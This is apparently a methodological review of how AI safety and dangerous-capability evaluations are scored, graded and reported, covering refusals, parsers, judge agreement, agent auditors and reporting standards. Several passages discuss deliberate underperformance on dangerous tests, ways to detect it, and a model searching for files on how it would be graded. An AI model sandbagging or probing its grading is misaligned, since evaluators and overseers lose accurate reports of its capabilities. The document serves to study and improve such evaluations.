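Because the fallback is random, whether the alarm goes off also depends on the random seed. The fallback guesses 10 of the 40 refused questions correctly on average, but with about 18% of seeds it guesses seven or fewer correctly, and the score stays below 50%.

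The 42% is the accuracy a user gets from the model as released, provided the user can't get around the refusals. The 70% is closer to the accuracy the model would have without refusals, which matters more if its weights are public, because other people can retrain it to stop refusing. But using the 70% this way assumes that the refused questions are no harder for the model than the others. Without refusals, its accuracy could be anywhere from 42%, if it got all 40 refused questions wrong, to 82%, if it got them all right. The alarm level lies inside this range, so no way of scoring these replies can show whether the model is above it. The developer needs answers to the refused questions, for example from a version of the model that has not yet been trained to refuse.

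### Refusals and images in one biology evaluation

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting virology experiments, and 172 of them (about 62%) require images. Reflection AI left these out and compared Beam with 12 other open models on the remaining 107. Beam scored 52%, while human experts had scored 21.1% on the same subset. Reflection AI warns that its results don't apply to the complete multimodal benchmark. Because it left out every question with images, image resizing could not have affected the scores.

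Each question has four to ten statements, and the model has to select every correct one and no others. A random fallback would earn very little, because a random selection is right once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. But partly correct answers also earn nothing, so a model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently, gets only $0.9^7 \approx 48\%$ of seven-statement questions right. An alarm level chosen for four-option questions would therefore be too high for this test.

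Reflection AI also found and fixed a parsing error. The prompt showed the answer format with a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the sign into their answers, so the parser treated clear answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign from every model's replies to avoid underestimating the models' capabilities, but it doesn't report how many answers this recovered.

The virology test counts refusals as wrong, and Reflection AI didn't count them separately. It did count them separately for World-Class Biology, a set of 96 open-ended research questions. Beam refused 4.9% of the time and scored 37.9%. Excluding refusals raised its score to 39.8% and moved it from eighth to sixth of the 13 models. PhD-level biologists averaged less than 14%, so Beam is well above them either way. But Reflection AI bases its risk rating partly on how Beam compares with other open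 models, and Beam's closest competitors were within half a point, so a 2-point change can matter.

On a DNA-design task with software tools, the scoring of a few unsuccessful attempts had a larger effect. Beam succeeded in 23 of 30 attempts, failed in four, refused once and ran out of time twice. Reflection AI left out the two timeouts and reported 82.1%. Leaving out the refusal too would give 85.2%, and counting all three as failures would give 76.7%.

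There is little direct evidence on image questions. Reflection AI didn't run them, and the multimodal replies that Hasan and Lwowski rescored came from general benchmarks. Their results make it likely that a fallback could move an image-based virology score by several points if many replies were unreadable, but this is an inference.

### How well do graders recognise harm?

MM-SafetyBench, a widely used test of harmful compliance, combines images with harmful questions from 13 scenarios, such as fraud and hate speech. The usual metric is the share of replies that a grader labels unsafe. *ESC* (2026) follows the benchmark's official procedure, in which a judge model generates a verdict of at most five tokens on each reply, and code then searches the verdict for "safe" or "unsafe". The search order matters because "unsafe" contains "safe", so code that looked for "safe" first could count every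 harmful reply as safe.

For VLSafe, another multimodal benchmark, *ESC* uses a judge that also counts a reply as safe if it ignores the request and, for example, describes the image instead. This is reasonable because the user receives no harmful help, but it gives a model that misinterpreted the request the same credit as one that detected the danger.

Researchers usually test a grader by comparing its verdicts with human labels. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) and *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) did this for multimodal models. Two studies of text-only models, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) and *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), also tested keyword rules, which look for phrases such as "I cannot".

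| Study | Replies checked | Grader | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* | 100, multimodal | GPT-5.2 as judge | 97% |
| *Lingua-SafetyBench* | 3,840, multimodal | GPT-5 as judge | 93.4% |
| *Lingua-SafetyBench* | The same 3,840 | Safety classifier | 92.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | 300, multimodal | Two judges combined | 81.3% |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | Replies to 450 text prompts | Safety classifier | 96.3% |
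| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | The same replies | Keyword rule | 90.0% |
| Quan and colleagues | 200, text-only | Keyword rule | 77.5% |

Figures from different studies are hard to compare. Kim and colleagues chose many politically and culturally sensitive replies, which are harder to grade. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* left out replies on which its human annotators disagreed. The text-only studies measured whether the model refused, which is a simpler question than whether the reply was harmful. The 6-point gap between the classifier and the keyword rule is better evidence than differences between studies, because both graded the same replies. Keyword rules probably do worse on multimodal replies too, but none of the three multimodal comparisons in the table includes one.

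A keyword rule can greatly distort a refusal rate. The rule Quan and colleagues tested missed 41 of 94 refusals and wrongly counted only about four other replies as refusals, so it would have given a refusal rate of 28.5% when the true rate was 47%. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that produce both text and images, checks only the first 20 characters for refusal keywords, so it could miss a refusal that follows a polite opening.

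Graders can also mislabel other replies as refusals. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a text-only study, keywords and a small judge model labelled 218,901 replies as refusals. According to a rule that the researchers had checked against human labels, 36.5% of these were probably not refusals. Correcting the labels did not overturn the study's main finding.

A judge that usually agrees with people can still get the harm rate wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and a judge is right 93% of the time on both harmful and harmless replies. It will flag about 46 of the harmful replies and 67 of the harmless ones, so the measured harm rate will be 11.3% instead of 5%. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), judges flagged 352 of 1,435 replies to benign prompts as harmful, while people found harm in about 45.

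A general judge model may miss harm that it lacks the expertise to detect. Quan and colleagues asked 32 text models for protein sequences with toxic properties and checked the results with specialised software. The best judge model recognised only 17.5% of the sequences that the software flagged, though the software predicts toxicity and does not confirm it.

### The same replies, two harm rates

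Kim and colleagues provide the clearest multimodal example of how the grading rule changes a harm rate. They adapted MM-SafetyBench for Korean users and tested 12 models, with GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-235B judging every reply. The average unsafe rate was 37.9% when a flag from either judge counted, and 19.2% when both judges had to flag a reply. So about half of the flagged replies were flagged by only one judge.

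Two examples suggest that the judges applied different definitions of harm. One reply mocked protesting workers. GPT-5 nano passed it because it contained no usable instructions, while Qwen flagged its demeaning tone. The other reply listed manipulation techniques, which GPT-5 nano flagged as usable instructions and Qwen passed as educational. If a reply counted as harmful only when both judges flagged it, both replies would pass, although each is harmful by one reasonable definition.

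The most and least vulnerable models were the same under all four rules that Kim and colleagues tried, but the middle of the ranking was much less stable. The rank correlation with the either-judge rule fell as low as 0.69, which corresponds to a typical move of 2.7 places among the 12 models. Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe the ranking as highly stable. The choice of rule matters more if a developer has to meet an absolute limit. An average model would fail a 30% limit under the either-judge rule but pass it easily if both judges had to agree.

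A single judge can give different results if its cut-off changes. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to score whether multimodal assistants had understood the danger in a situation. Of 225 replies, 62.7% counted as showing understanding with a cut-off of 3, and 56.9% with a cut-off of 4. The rate based on human labels was 66.2%. The researchers chose 3, partly because it came closer to the human rate.

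A newer judge model isn't necessarily more accurate than an older one. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a multimodal benchmark about safety in daily life, reports that judges from the GPT-5 series were less accurate than the older GPT-4o because they put too much weight on whether a reply strictly violated the safety warning.

People also disagree about harm, which limits how well any judge can match them. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

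$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. In *MUSE* (2026), a platform for multimodal safety tests, two people's labels had a kappa of 0.56 on whether a model had fully complied with a request. On whether it had given any help at all, kappa was 0.69. The judge's agreement with people was similar on both questions, at 0.61 and 0.57. A harm rate based on full compliance therefore depends more on who labels the replies.

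A content filter blocked 30 of the 170 replies in the same validation, so they have no valid judge label. The harm rate for the whole sample could differ by almost 18 percentage points depending on whether the judge would have labeled all or none of them harmful. If the filter mostly blocked harmful replies, leaving them out would make the model look safer.

### Models that audit computer-use agents

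A computer-use agent operates a desktop by clicking and typing, so its evaluator has to judge what it did as well as what it wrote. In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) gave five models the agent's instructions and the final screenshot, and asked whether the agent had completed the task. They compared the models' verdicts with the results of each benchmark's own checks.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Three open models | Kappa, GPT-4o and Claude |
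|---|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 91% | 89% | 82–87% | 0.76 |
| OSWorld | 77% | 79% | 68–73% | 0.71 |
| Windows Agent Arena | 71% | 75% | 66–69% | 0.66 |

Across all pairs of auditors, kappa ranged from 0.54 to 0.76. It might seem safe to trust a verdict when two auditors agree, but these figures suggest otherwise. On Windows Agent Arena, GPT-4o was wrong on 29% of tasks and Claude on 25%. If each said "done" about half the time, a kappa of 0.66 means that they disagreed on about 17% of tasks. With only two possible verdicts, auditors who are both wrong must agree with each other, so the share of tasks on which both were wrong is

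$$\frac{29 + 25 - 17}{2} = 18.5\%.$$

The auditors agreed on 83% of tasks, and about 22% of those shared verdicts were wrong. The 22% is only an estimate because Sumyk and Kosovan don't report how often each auditor marked a task "done", and some of the errors may be in the benchmark's own checks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that agreement between judges of harmful text was also not a reliable sign that they were right.

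*CUAAudit* measured task completion and explicitly leaves safety and harmful side effects to other work. Applying its result to safety is therefore an inference, but one cause of that result would also affect safety evaluations. A final screenshot often doesn't show background changes, such as a deleted file or a sent message. The study's auditors are old models, and current ones would probably read the screen better, but they still couldn't see an action that left no trace on it. A record of the agent's actions would help more than another auditor with the same screenshot.

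### Can a low score be traced to its cause?

A low score on a dangerous-capability test may mean the model lacks the capability. It may also result from refusals, the evaluation harness or deliberate underperformance. Different checks can help separate these causes.

| Possible cause | Check | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Label refusals separately from wrong answers | Many refusals, with high accuracy on the other questions |
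| Parse failure | Have people read the saved replies, then regrade them | The score rises although the replies are the same |
| Replies cut off | Raise the token limit and run the test again | More replies reach an answer |
| Lost image detail | Send close-ups, or give the same information as text | The score rises most on questions about small details |
| Deliberate underperformance | Compare with similar but harmless tests, and read the model's reasoning | The model does unexpectedly badly only on dangerous questions |

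The protein test by Quan and colleagues shows why evaluations should count refusals separately from failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 and Ministral-3-8B both scored 0.0%, meaning that none of their replies contained a sequence that passed every check for plausibility and predicted toxicity. Claude refused every request, while Ministral refused none but gave a sequence of valid length in only 0.6% of its replies. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3 also scored nearly the same, at 24.1% and 24.4%, although GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none.

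Quan and colleagues attribute the low scores of models that rarely refuse to limited biological ability. That is plausible for most of them, but the harness could have contributed. Open models had at most 2,048 tokens per reply, which may have cut off some that reason at length. QwQ-32B, one such model, gave a valid sequence only 7.1% of the time, but DeepSeek-R1, another, managed 71.9%, so the limit can't be a problem for all of them. The parser takes the longest unbroken run of amino-acid letters and requires at least 15. Unless the code removes spaces first, it would reject a sequence printed in groups of ten. Reading the failed replies would show whether either problem occurred.

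Weak models can look safe on multimodal tests of harmful compliance too. *UniSAFE* compares four open models' scores on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level problems, with their rates of unsafe text. Show-o was lowest on both, at 27.4% on MMMU and 6.9% unsafe text. BAGEL scored 55.3% on MMMU, and 47.5% of its text replies were unsafe. Four models are too few to establish a general rule. Show-o's low rate of unsafe text is only weak evidence that it recognises harmful requests, because 60.6% of the images it produced were unsafe.

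Researchers can check whether a model knows an answer but can't read the question by presenting the same information as text and as an image. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,500 ordinary questions, 500 of which tested knowledge and needed no picture. On those 500, GPT-5.2 scored 83.2% with text and 70.2% with images of the text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.0% and 89.4%. A dangerous-knowledge test that showed its questions as images could therefore underestimate GPT-5.2 by about 13 points and Gemini hardly at all. The check works for labels and tables, but a text description of a microscope photo might give away the answer, so close-ups are a better test for such photos.

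Human labels of parse failures, like those Hasan and Lwowski collected, are a good start, but their "no answer" label covers refusals, vague descriptions and replies that ran out of tokens. A safety evaluation would need to separate these, because a refusal depends on the model's training, while a truncated reply may depend only on the harness.

Deliberate underperformance is the hardest cause to rule out. A model that intentionally picks wrong options can still write clear replies, so better parsing and larger images would not change its score. A score far below chance would be suspicious. Guessing on 100 four-option questions gives about 25 right answers, with a standard error of 4.3, so a model with only 12 would be unlikely to be guessing. But this test would miss a model that gave random answers, or only a few deliberately wrong ones. It also doesn't work for the format of the Virology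 Capabilities Test, where guessing already scores close to zero.

Beam's rankings on related tests give some evidence that it didn't deliberately underperform on dangerous questions alone. It ranked eighth of 13 models on general molecular biology, tied for third on virology and came first on questions about pathogens that could serve as weapons. If it had underperformed only on dangerous questions, its rank should have fallen as the topics became more dangerous. The rankings don't rule out deliberate underperformance on every test.

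Reflection AI also reviewed what the models did during its DNA-design tasks. Beam was among the most active in searching for files about how its work would be graded, but found nothing that could have helped it. A model could use such information either to raise its score or to lower it. On another task, which tested whether agents could evade DNA-order screening, Beam averaged 27.9% but reached 51.6% when only the best of three attempts at each sequence counted. Even if Beam never held back, the average would understate what a person could get from it by trying several times.

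## What should a reproducible safety evaluation specify?

An outsider can check a published score in two ways. One is to grade the saved replies again, which should give exactly the same number. The other is to run the whole test again, which should give a similar one. Regrading needs the replies, the reference answers and all the scoring code. Rerunning also needs the prompts, images and settings, and even then some replies may differ. As NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) notes, a model's output can vary at temperature 0, for instance because the provider groups requests into different batches. (NAAIMES is a network of nine countries and the European Union that develops methods for evaluating AI.)

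Few published results include enough information for a rerun. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results from 30 organisations and checked whether the basic settings were reported for each combination of model, benchmark and metric. For most benchmarks, it required only the temperature and the maximum reply length, but 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one required setting. For 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outside group had reported results. The outside groups' records contained 16.6% of the required settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

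Some of the missing settings may appear in papers that the data sources did not capture. But the requirement was also very low, since a record with a temperature and a reply length would pass even if it left out the prompt, the image size and the parser.

### Ten things to record

Each item in this table guards against a known problem, usually one that researchers have measured.

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
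|---|---|
| Toolkit commit and library versions | An update changes the scores, as VLMEvalKit's new answer matching did in August 2025 |
| Edition and subset of the test, with a checksum | Two teams use different questions, such as the 378-problem and 500-problem versions of MBPP |
| Model version, provider and active safeguards | The provider serves a compressed copy, or a filter blocks some replies |
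| Full prompt as sent | A vague instruction takes a POPE score from 88.4 to 0 in one toolkit |
| Image as received | A service shrinks the photo, or rejects it, as happened on 215 of 601 questions |
| Generation settings | A short limit cuts replies off, and a GSM8K score of 93% becomes 0.08% |
| Parser code, including which match it keeps | Keeping the first option letter and not the last costs a reasoning model 9.5 points |
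| Fallback | Unreadable replies earn a model up to 22 points on MMAD |
| Judge version and the judge's prompt | Another judge moves the score by up to 7 points on open-ended tasks |
| Raw replies | Nobody can correct a parser error like the one that gave a model 8.9% on MMMU |

A commit identifies one exact state of a software project. It is more precise than a version number, but it doesn't cover changes an evaluator has made on their own computer, so the evaluator needs to publish those too.

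A safety evaluation should specify the prompt as the final text, after the harness has filled in its template and added the model's chat format. The template alone would not reveal a mistake in the chat format.

The image the model receives is the hardest item to record. With an open model, the harness can save the image after the image processor resizes it, but a commercial service doesn't show the evaluator the resized image. The evaluator can still save the exact file sent, the date, the service's detail setting and the number of image tokens the service counted. If the provider later changes its resizing rule, the token count for the same file will probably change too.

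### OmniEvaluator's run record

OmniEvaluator, the software that Lee and colleagues used to compare two toolkits, already saves much of this. For each run, it records the prompt template, generation settings, model revision, benchmark version, metric settings, replies and scores. A user can load an old record to repeat the run.

The paper prints the entry for one question about a video. It contains:

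- the location of the video file, with a note that the harness took 64 evenly spaced frames
- the question, "What happened after ...?", and the correct option, A
- the raw reply, "A. Ate the medicine."
- the extracted answer, "A"
- the score, an exact match of 1.0

From the reply and the extracted answer, a reader can see that the parser dropped the option's text and kept the right letter.

A safety evaluation would need a few more fields than this example has. The file location doesn't prove that the video is unchanged, so the entry needs a checksum. It also needs the size of the frames the model received. If a fallback picked A for an unreadable reply, the extracted answer could look the same as if the model had chosen A, so a separate field should show whether the fallback ran. Another field should mark refusals.

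Complete records make it possible to trace errors, but they don't prevent them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in a toolkit can pass into OmniEvaluator's scores, and their leaderboard has some implausible scores.

### What to report next to the score

Hasan and Lwowski make three recommendations for multiple-choice benchmarks:

- Report the non-compliance rate, and state which part of the reply the parser searches and which letter it keeps if it finds several.
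- Report accuracy under both an abstaining rule and the closest-option rule.
- When the difference matters, have people read the replies and record what the model answered.

They describe the range between the two scores as a measure of how much the rule matters. The true accuracy may fall outside this range, because both rules can be wrong in the same direction.

The closest-option rule is a poor choice for a safety test, because it can give credit when two strings resemble each other by chance. A better second score adds the right answers that people find in the unreadable replies. Hasan and Lwowski estimate that this takes one person-day per benchmark, which is practical. A judge model that agrees with the human labels can then grade the remaining replies.

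One day's work can be enough because people don't need to read every reply. If $A$ is the accuracy under the abstaining rule, $c$ the non-compliance rate and $a$ the share of unreadable replies that contain the right answer, then

$$\text{corrected accuracy} = A + c\,a, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{correction}} = c\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of unreadable replies that people have read, chosen at random. Suppose 20% of replies are unreadable and 30 of the 100 that people read contain the right answer. The correction is 6 points, with a standard error of only 0.9.

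The estimate of one day comes mainly from questions with yes-or-no answers. A harmful-compliance test would probably take much longer, because judging whether a reply gives harmful help may require a biologist or a security expert.

Safety evaluations should also report refusals separately from other unreadable replies, since the treatment of refusals alone can decide whether a score causes alarm.

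A safety evaluation should report how much its scores vary with the prompt format. An evaluator can choose perhaps eight reasonable formats before the test and report the lowest, average and highest scores. Sampling error should be reported separately, and the formula for a single proportion is a reasonable start. NIST, the US standards agency, proposes generalised linear mixed models, which estimate question difficulty and AI models' ability together. NIST demonstrated this method on 22 AI models and three text benchmarks, and considers it more precise than current techniques in many cases.

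### One harness for all models or the best for each?

Toolkit builders mostly favour one harness for every model. VLMEvalKit uses the same prompt template for all models by default, and Lee and colleagues built OmniEvaluator to test a model on every kind of input "under one configuration". A shared harness stops developers from tuning the prompt for their own model while running its competitors on default settings, and makes it easier to see whether a new version of a model has improved.

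But a shared harness can badly underestimate a model that it doesn't suit, as Kimi-K3's results in different agent harnesses showed.

Government evaluators are more willing to adapt the harness, because they often want to know the most a model can do. They call this capability elicitation, though NIST uses the term "performance optimisation". When elicitation is the goal, NAAIMES recommends refining prompts and settings for the model, since evaluators learn little about a model's abilities from a prompt that works badly for it. The UK AI Security Institute has published its own elicitation protocol.

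NAAIMES would allow prompts and generation settings to vary with the purpose of the test, but calls for the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. This is sensible if "the same" means the same standard for a right answer, because a single parser can misread one model's replies much more often than another's, as the tests of five extraction rules on reasoning models showed. People could detect this by checking a sample of replies from each model.

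In symbols, a fixed harness $h_0$ gives model $m$ the score $F_m$, and a search over a set of harnesses $\mathcal{H}$ gives $E_m$:

$$F_m = S_{m,h_0}, \qquad E_m = \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} S_{m,h}.$$

$E_m$ can be too high because picking the highest score favors prompts that did well by chance. Suppose a model would get half of all possible questions right with any of ten prompts, and the evaluator tries all ten on 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would average about 57.7%, even though the true accuracy with every prompt is 50%. The real bias would be smaller because all ten prompts are tested on the same questions.

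To avoid this bias, NAAIMES recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets. The evaluator explores with two to five questions, tunes the prompt on 70–80% of the total, and calculates the final score on the remaining 20–30%. In a small test of 200 questions, only about 50 would remain for the final score, and its 95% confidence interval would extend about 14 points either way. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets matters more. An evaluator with few dangerous questions might do better to tune the prompt on harmless questions in the same format.

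A safety report may need both scores. $F_m$ is better for comparing models or tracking versions, while $E_m$ is better for deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous level, if the report also gives the number of settings tried. Even then, $E_m$ can be too low, because someone else may find a better prompt. Neither score necessarily reflects how the model behaves in the product customers use. To measure that, the evaluator has to test the product as sold, with its own prompt, image limits and safeguards.

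### Replies that are too dangerous to publish

Publishing the model's raw replies is the simplest way to let others check a score. But correct answers to a test on dangerous biology may help someone do harm. Published questions can also end up in training data, which would inflate later scores, so NAAIMES suggests keeping the questions or answers private.

NIST has started a programme called AITE that tests vision-language models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. MLCommons, an industry consortium, also keeps the official prompts for its AILuminate safety benchmark hidden.

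Evaluators can still release their code, settings, and a table of results without revealing the questions. The table can have one row per question, with an identification number, the extracted letter, the verdict, and whether the model refused or the fallback ran. Anyone can then recalculate the score with a different fallback or treatment of refusals, but trying a different parser requires the text of the replies.

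A companion set of harmless questions, with the same format and the same kinds of images, would help others check the parser if the evaluator published all the replies. Hasan and Lwowski's release is a good example to follow. It includes one stored reply per question for all eight benchmarks and all five models, the human labels, and software that repeats the analysis with one command. The companion set can't show how often a model refuses dangerous questions, so somebody outside the company, such as an auditor or a government institute, still has to read the replies to the dangerous questions.

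The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file of secret replies together with the score, so that an auditor can check months later that the replies are unchanged. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and even a tiny edit produces a different one. Before hashing the file, the evaluator should add a long random string to it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess the contents of a short file by hashing likely answers until one matched.

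Grading with a commercial judge also exposes internal data to the company that runs it, Lee and colleagues warn. A judge with downloadable weights avoids this because it can run on the evaluator's own computers.

### What do existing standards require?

Several standards cover part of this list, but most are voluntary.

| Standard | Legal force | Relevant requirements |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2, draft of January 2026 | Voluntary | A documented protocol that allows comparison between models, and a measure of uncertainty |
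| NAAIMES best practice, July 2026 | Guidance only | Full logs, judge logs, model version, provider, commit, prompt templates, generation settings and scoring configuration |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Companies choose whether to sign; the AI Act behind it is binding | Valid and reproducible evaluations, with sample inputs and outputs for the regulator |
| Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute | Optional software | Logs of prompts, replies, scores and configuration |
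| AILuminate, from MLCommons | Voluntary | Hidden prompts and a common set of evaluator models, which MLCommons controls |
| STREAM | Voluntary | A description of the test, the scoring and the model version in reports on chemical and biological risks |

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's January draft advises evaluators to treat internet access during a test as an especially important choice, because a model might look up the answers. NIST asked for comments on the draft by 31 March 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NAAIMES still cited the January draft in July.

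A newer NIST draft moves further away from a shared harness. It describes how organisations can build their own assessments instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests" (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). These assessments may fit an organisation's needs better, but two organisations' scores would be hard to compare unless both published their settings.

The NAAIMES document comes closest to the list of ten items. Its "scoring configurations" could include the parser and the fallback, although it doesn't name either. Its list of settings has no entry for images. It excludes tests of safeguards, such as refusal testing, so it applies to many dangerous-capability tests but not to tests of harmful compliance.

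The EU code has the strongest legal backing. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign its safety chapter to show they comply with the AI Act. As NAAIMES points out, Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Those terms are broad enough to cover every item in the list, but the details are left to the company and the regulator.

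Signatories also have to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Five are too few to find most parsing problems. If the parser fails on 10% of replies, the chance that all five samples look fine is $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$. With 50 samples, it would be about 0.5%.

Reuel and colleagues classify Inspect as a format for run data and STREAM as a partial framework for written reports. A company could use both, storing the replies in Inspect and explaining the test in a STREAM report. AILuminate makes comparisons easier because MLCommons, rather than the developer, controls the prompts and graders, but outsiders can't regrade replies to hidden prompts.

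### Auditors under the White House accord

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. According to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026), the companies set up their own safety controls and have them reviewed internally and externally.

On 3 December, the companies agreed that by the end of the year each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards for the controls. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

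The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and stop them from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. None of the commitments in these reports mentions prompts, scoring rules or saved replies, so a company could meet every deadline even if its auditor saw only a table of final scores.

Two people in auditing have also called for more detail. The head of the audit firm Schellman sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both have a commercial interest in demand for thorough audits, and Desai discloses that Schellman sells such services. Their concern is still reasonable, because reading replies and rerunning tests costs more than checking a company's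 paperwork.

The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Giving auditors the right to see the models' raw replies and run the scoring code themselves would be a useful addition.

### A completed reporting form

The form below describes LabSight, an invented test with 400 four-option questions about photographs of laboratory equipment. The test measures whether a model could help someone fix a failed experiment with a dangerous virus. Before the test, the developer decided that 60% accuracy would be cause for alarm.

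The released model scores 53.0% under the abstaining rule and 56.0% once people have read the replies that the software couldn't. It also refused 48 questions. If it had answered them all, its accuracy could have been from 56.0% to 68.0%, so this result doesn't show whether the model is above the 60% alarm level. The developer therefore tested a version without refusal training, using the best of 12 prompts. That version scored 65.5%, and its whole confidence interval lies above the alarm level.

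| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether the model reaches the alarm level of 60% |
| Test items | LabSight 1.2, all 400 questions; checksum published |
| Model | Example-VL, version of 3 November 2026, through the developer's own service; safeguards on |
| Toolkit | Inspect; commit and library versions in the public code; no local changes |
| Prompt | Full text saved for every question; public example from the companion set |
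| Image sent | Original JPEG, 3,000 × 2,000 pixels |
| Image received | 1,568 × 1,045 pixels by the service's published rule; 2,128 tokens counted; no photos rejected |
| Check for lost detail | 60 questions about small labels: 31 right with whole photos, 33 with close-ups |
| Generation | Temperature 0, high reasoning effort, at most 8,192 tokens; no replies cut off |
| Parser | Last option letter after the final "Answer:"; accepts brackets and full stops |
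| Fallback | Abstaining rule |
| Judge | Open-weight model, used only to label refusals; exact copy saved; agreed with people on 97 of 100 replies |
| Non-compliance rate | 68 of 400 (17.0%) |
| Refusals | 48 of 400 (12.0%) |
| Other unreadable replies | 20 of 400 (5.0%); two people found 12 right answers, 3 wrong answers and 5 replies with no answer |
| Accuracy, abstaining rule | 212 of 400: 53.0% (95% interval 48.1–57.9) |
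| Accuracy, with human reading | 224 of 400: 56.0% (51.1–60.9) |
| Accuracy, refusals excluded | 224 of 352: 63.6% (58.6–68.7) |
| Eight prompt formats, abstaining rule | Lowest 49.5%, average 52.5%, highest 55.0% |
| Second run, same settings | 6 of 400 verdicts changed |
| Highest capability found | 262 of 400: 65.5% (60.8–70.2); version without refusal training, best of 12 prompts, chosen on 60 separate questions |
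| Public material | Code, settings, verdict for each question, and 50 harmless companion questions with replies |
| Restricted material | Questions, photos and replies; external auditor has full access; hash published with the score |
| Decision | Alarm level reached |
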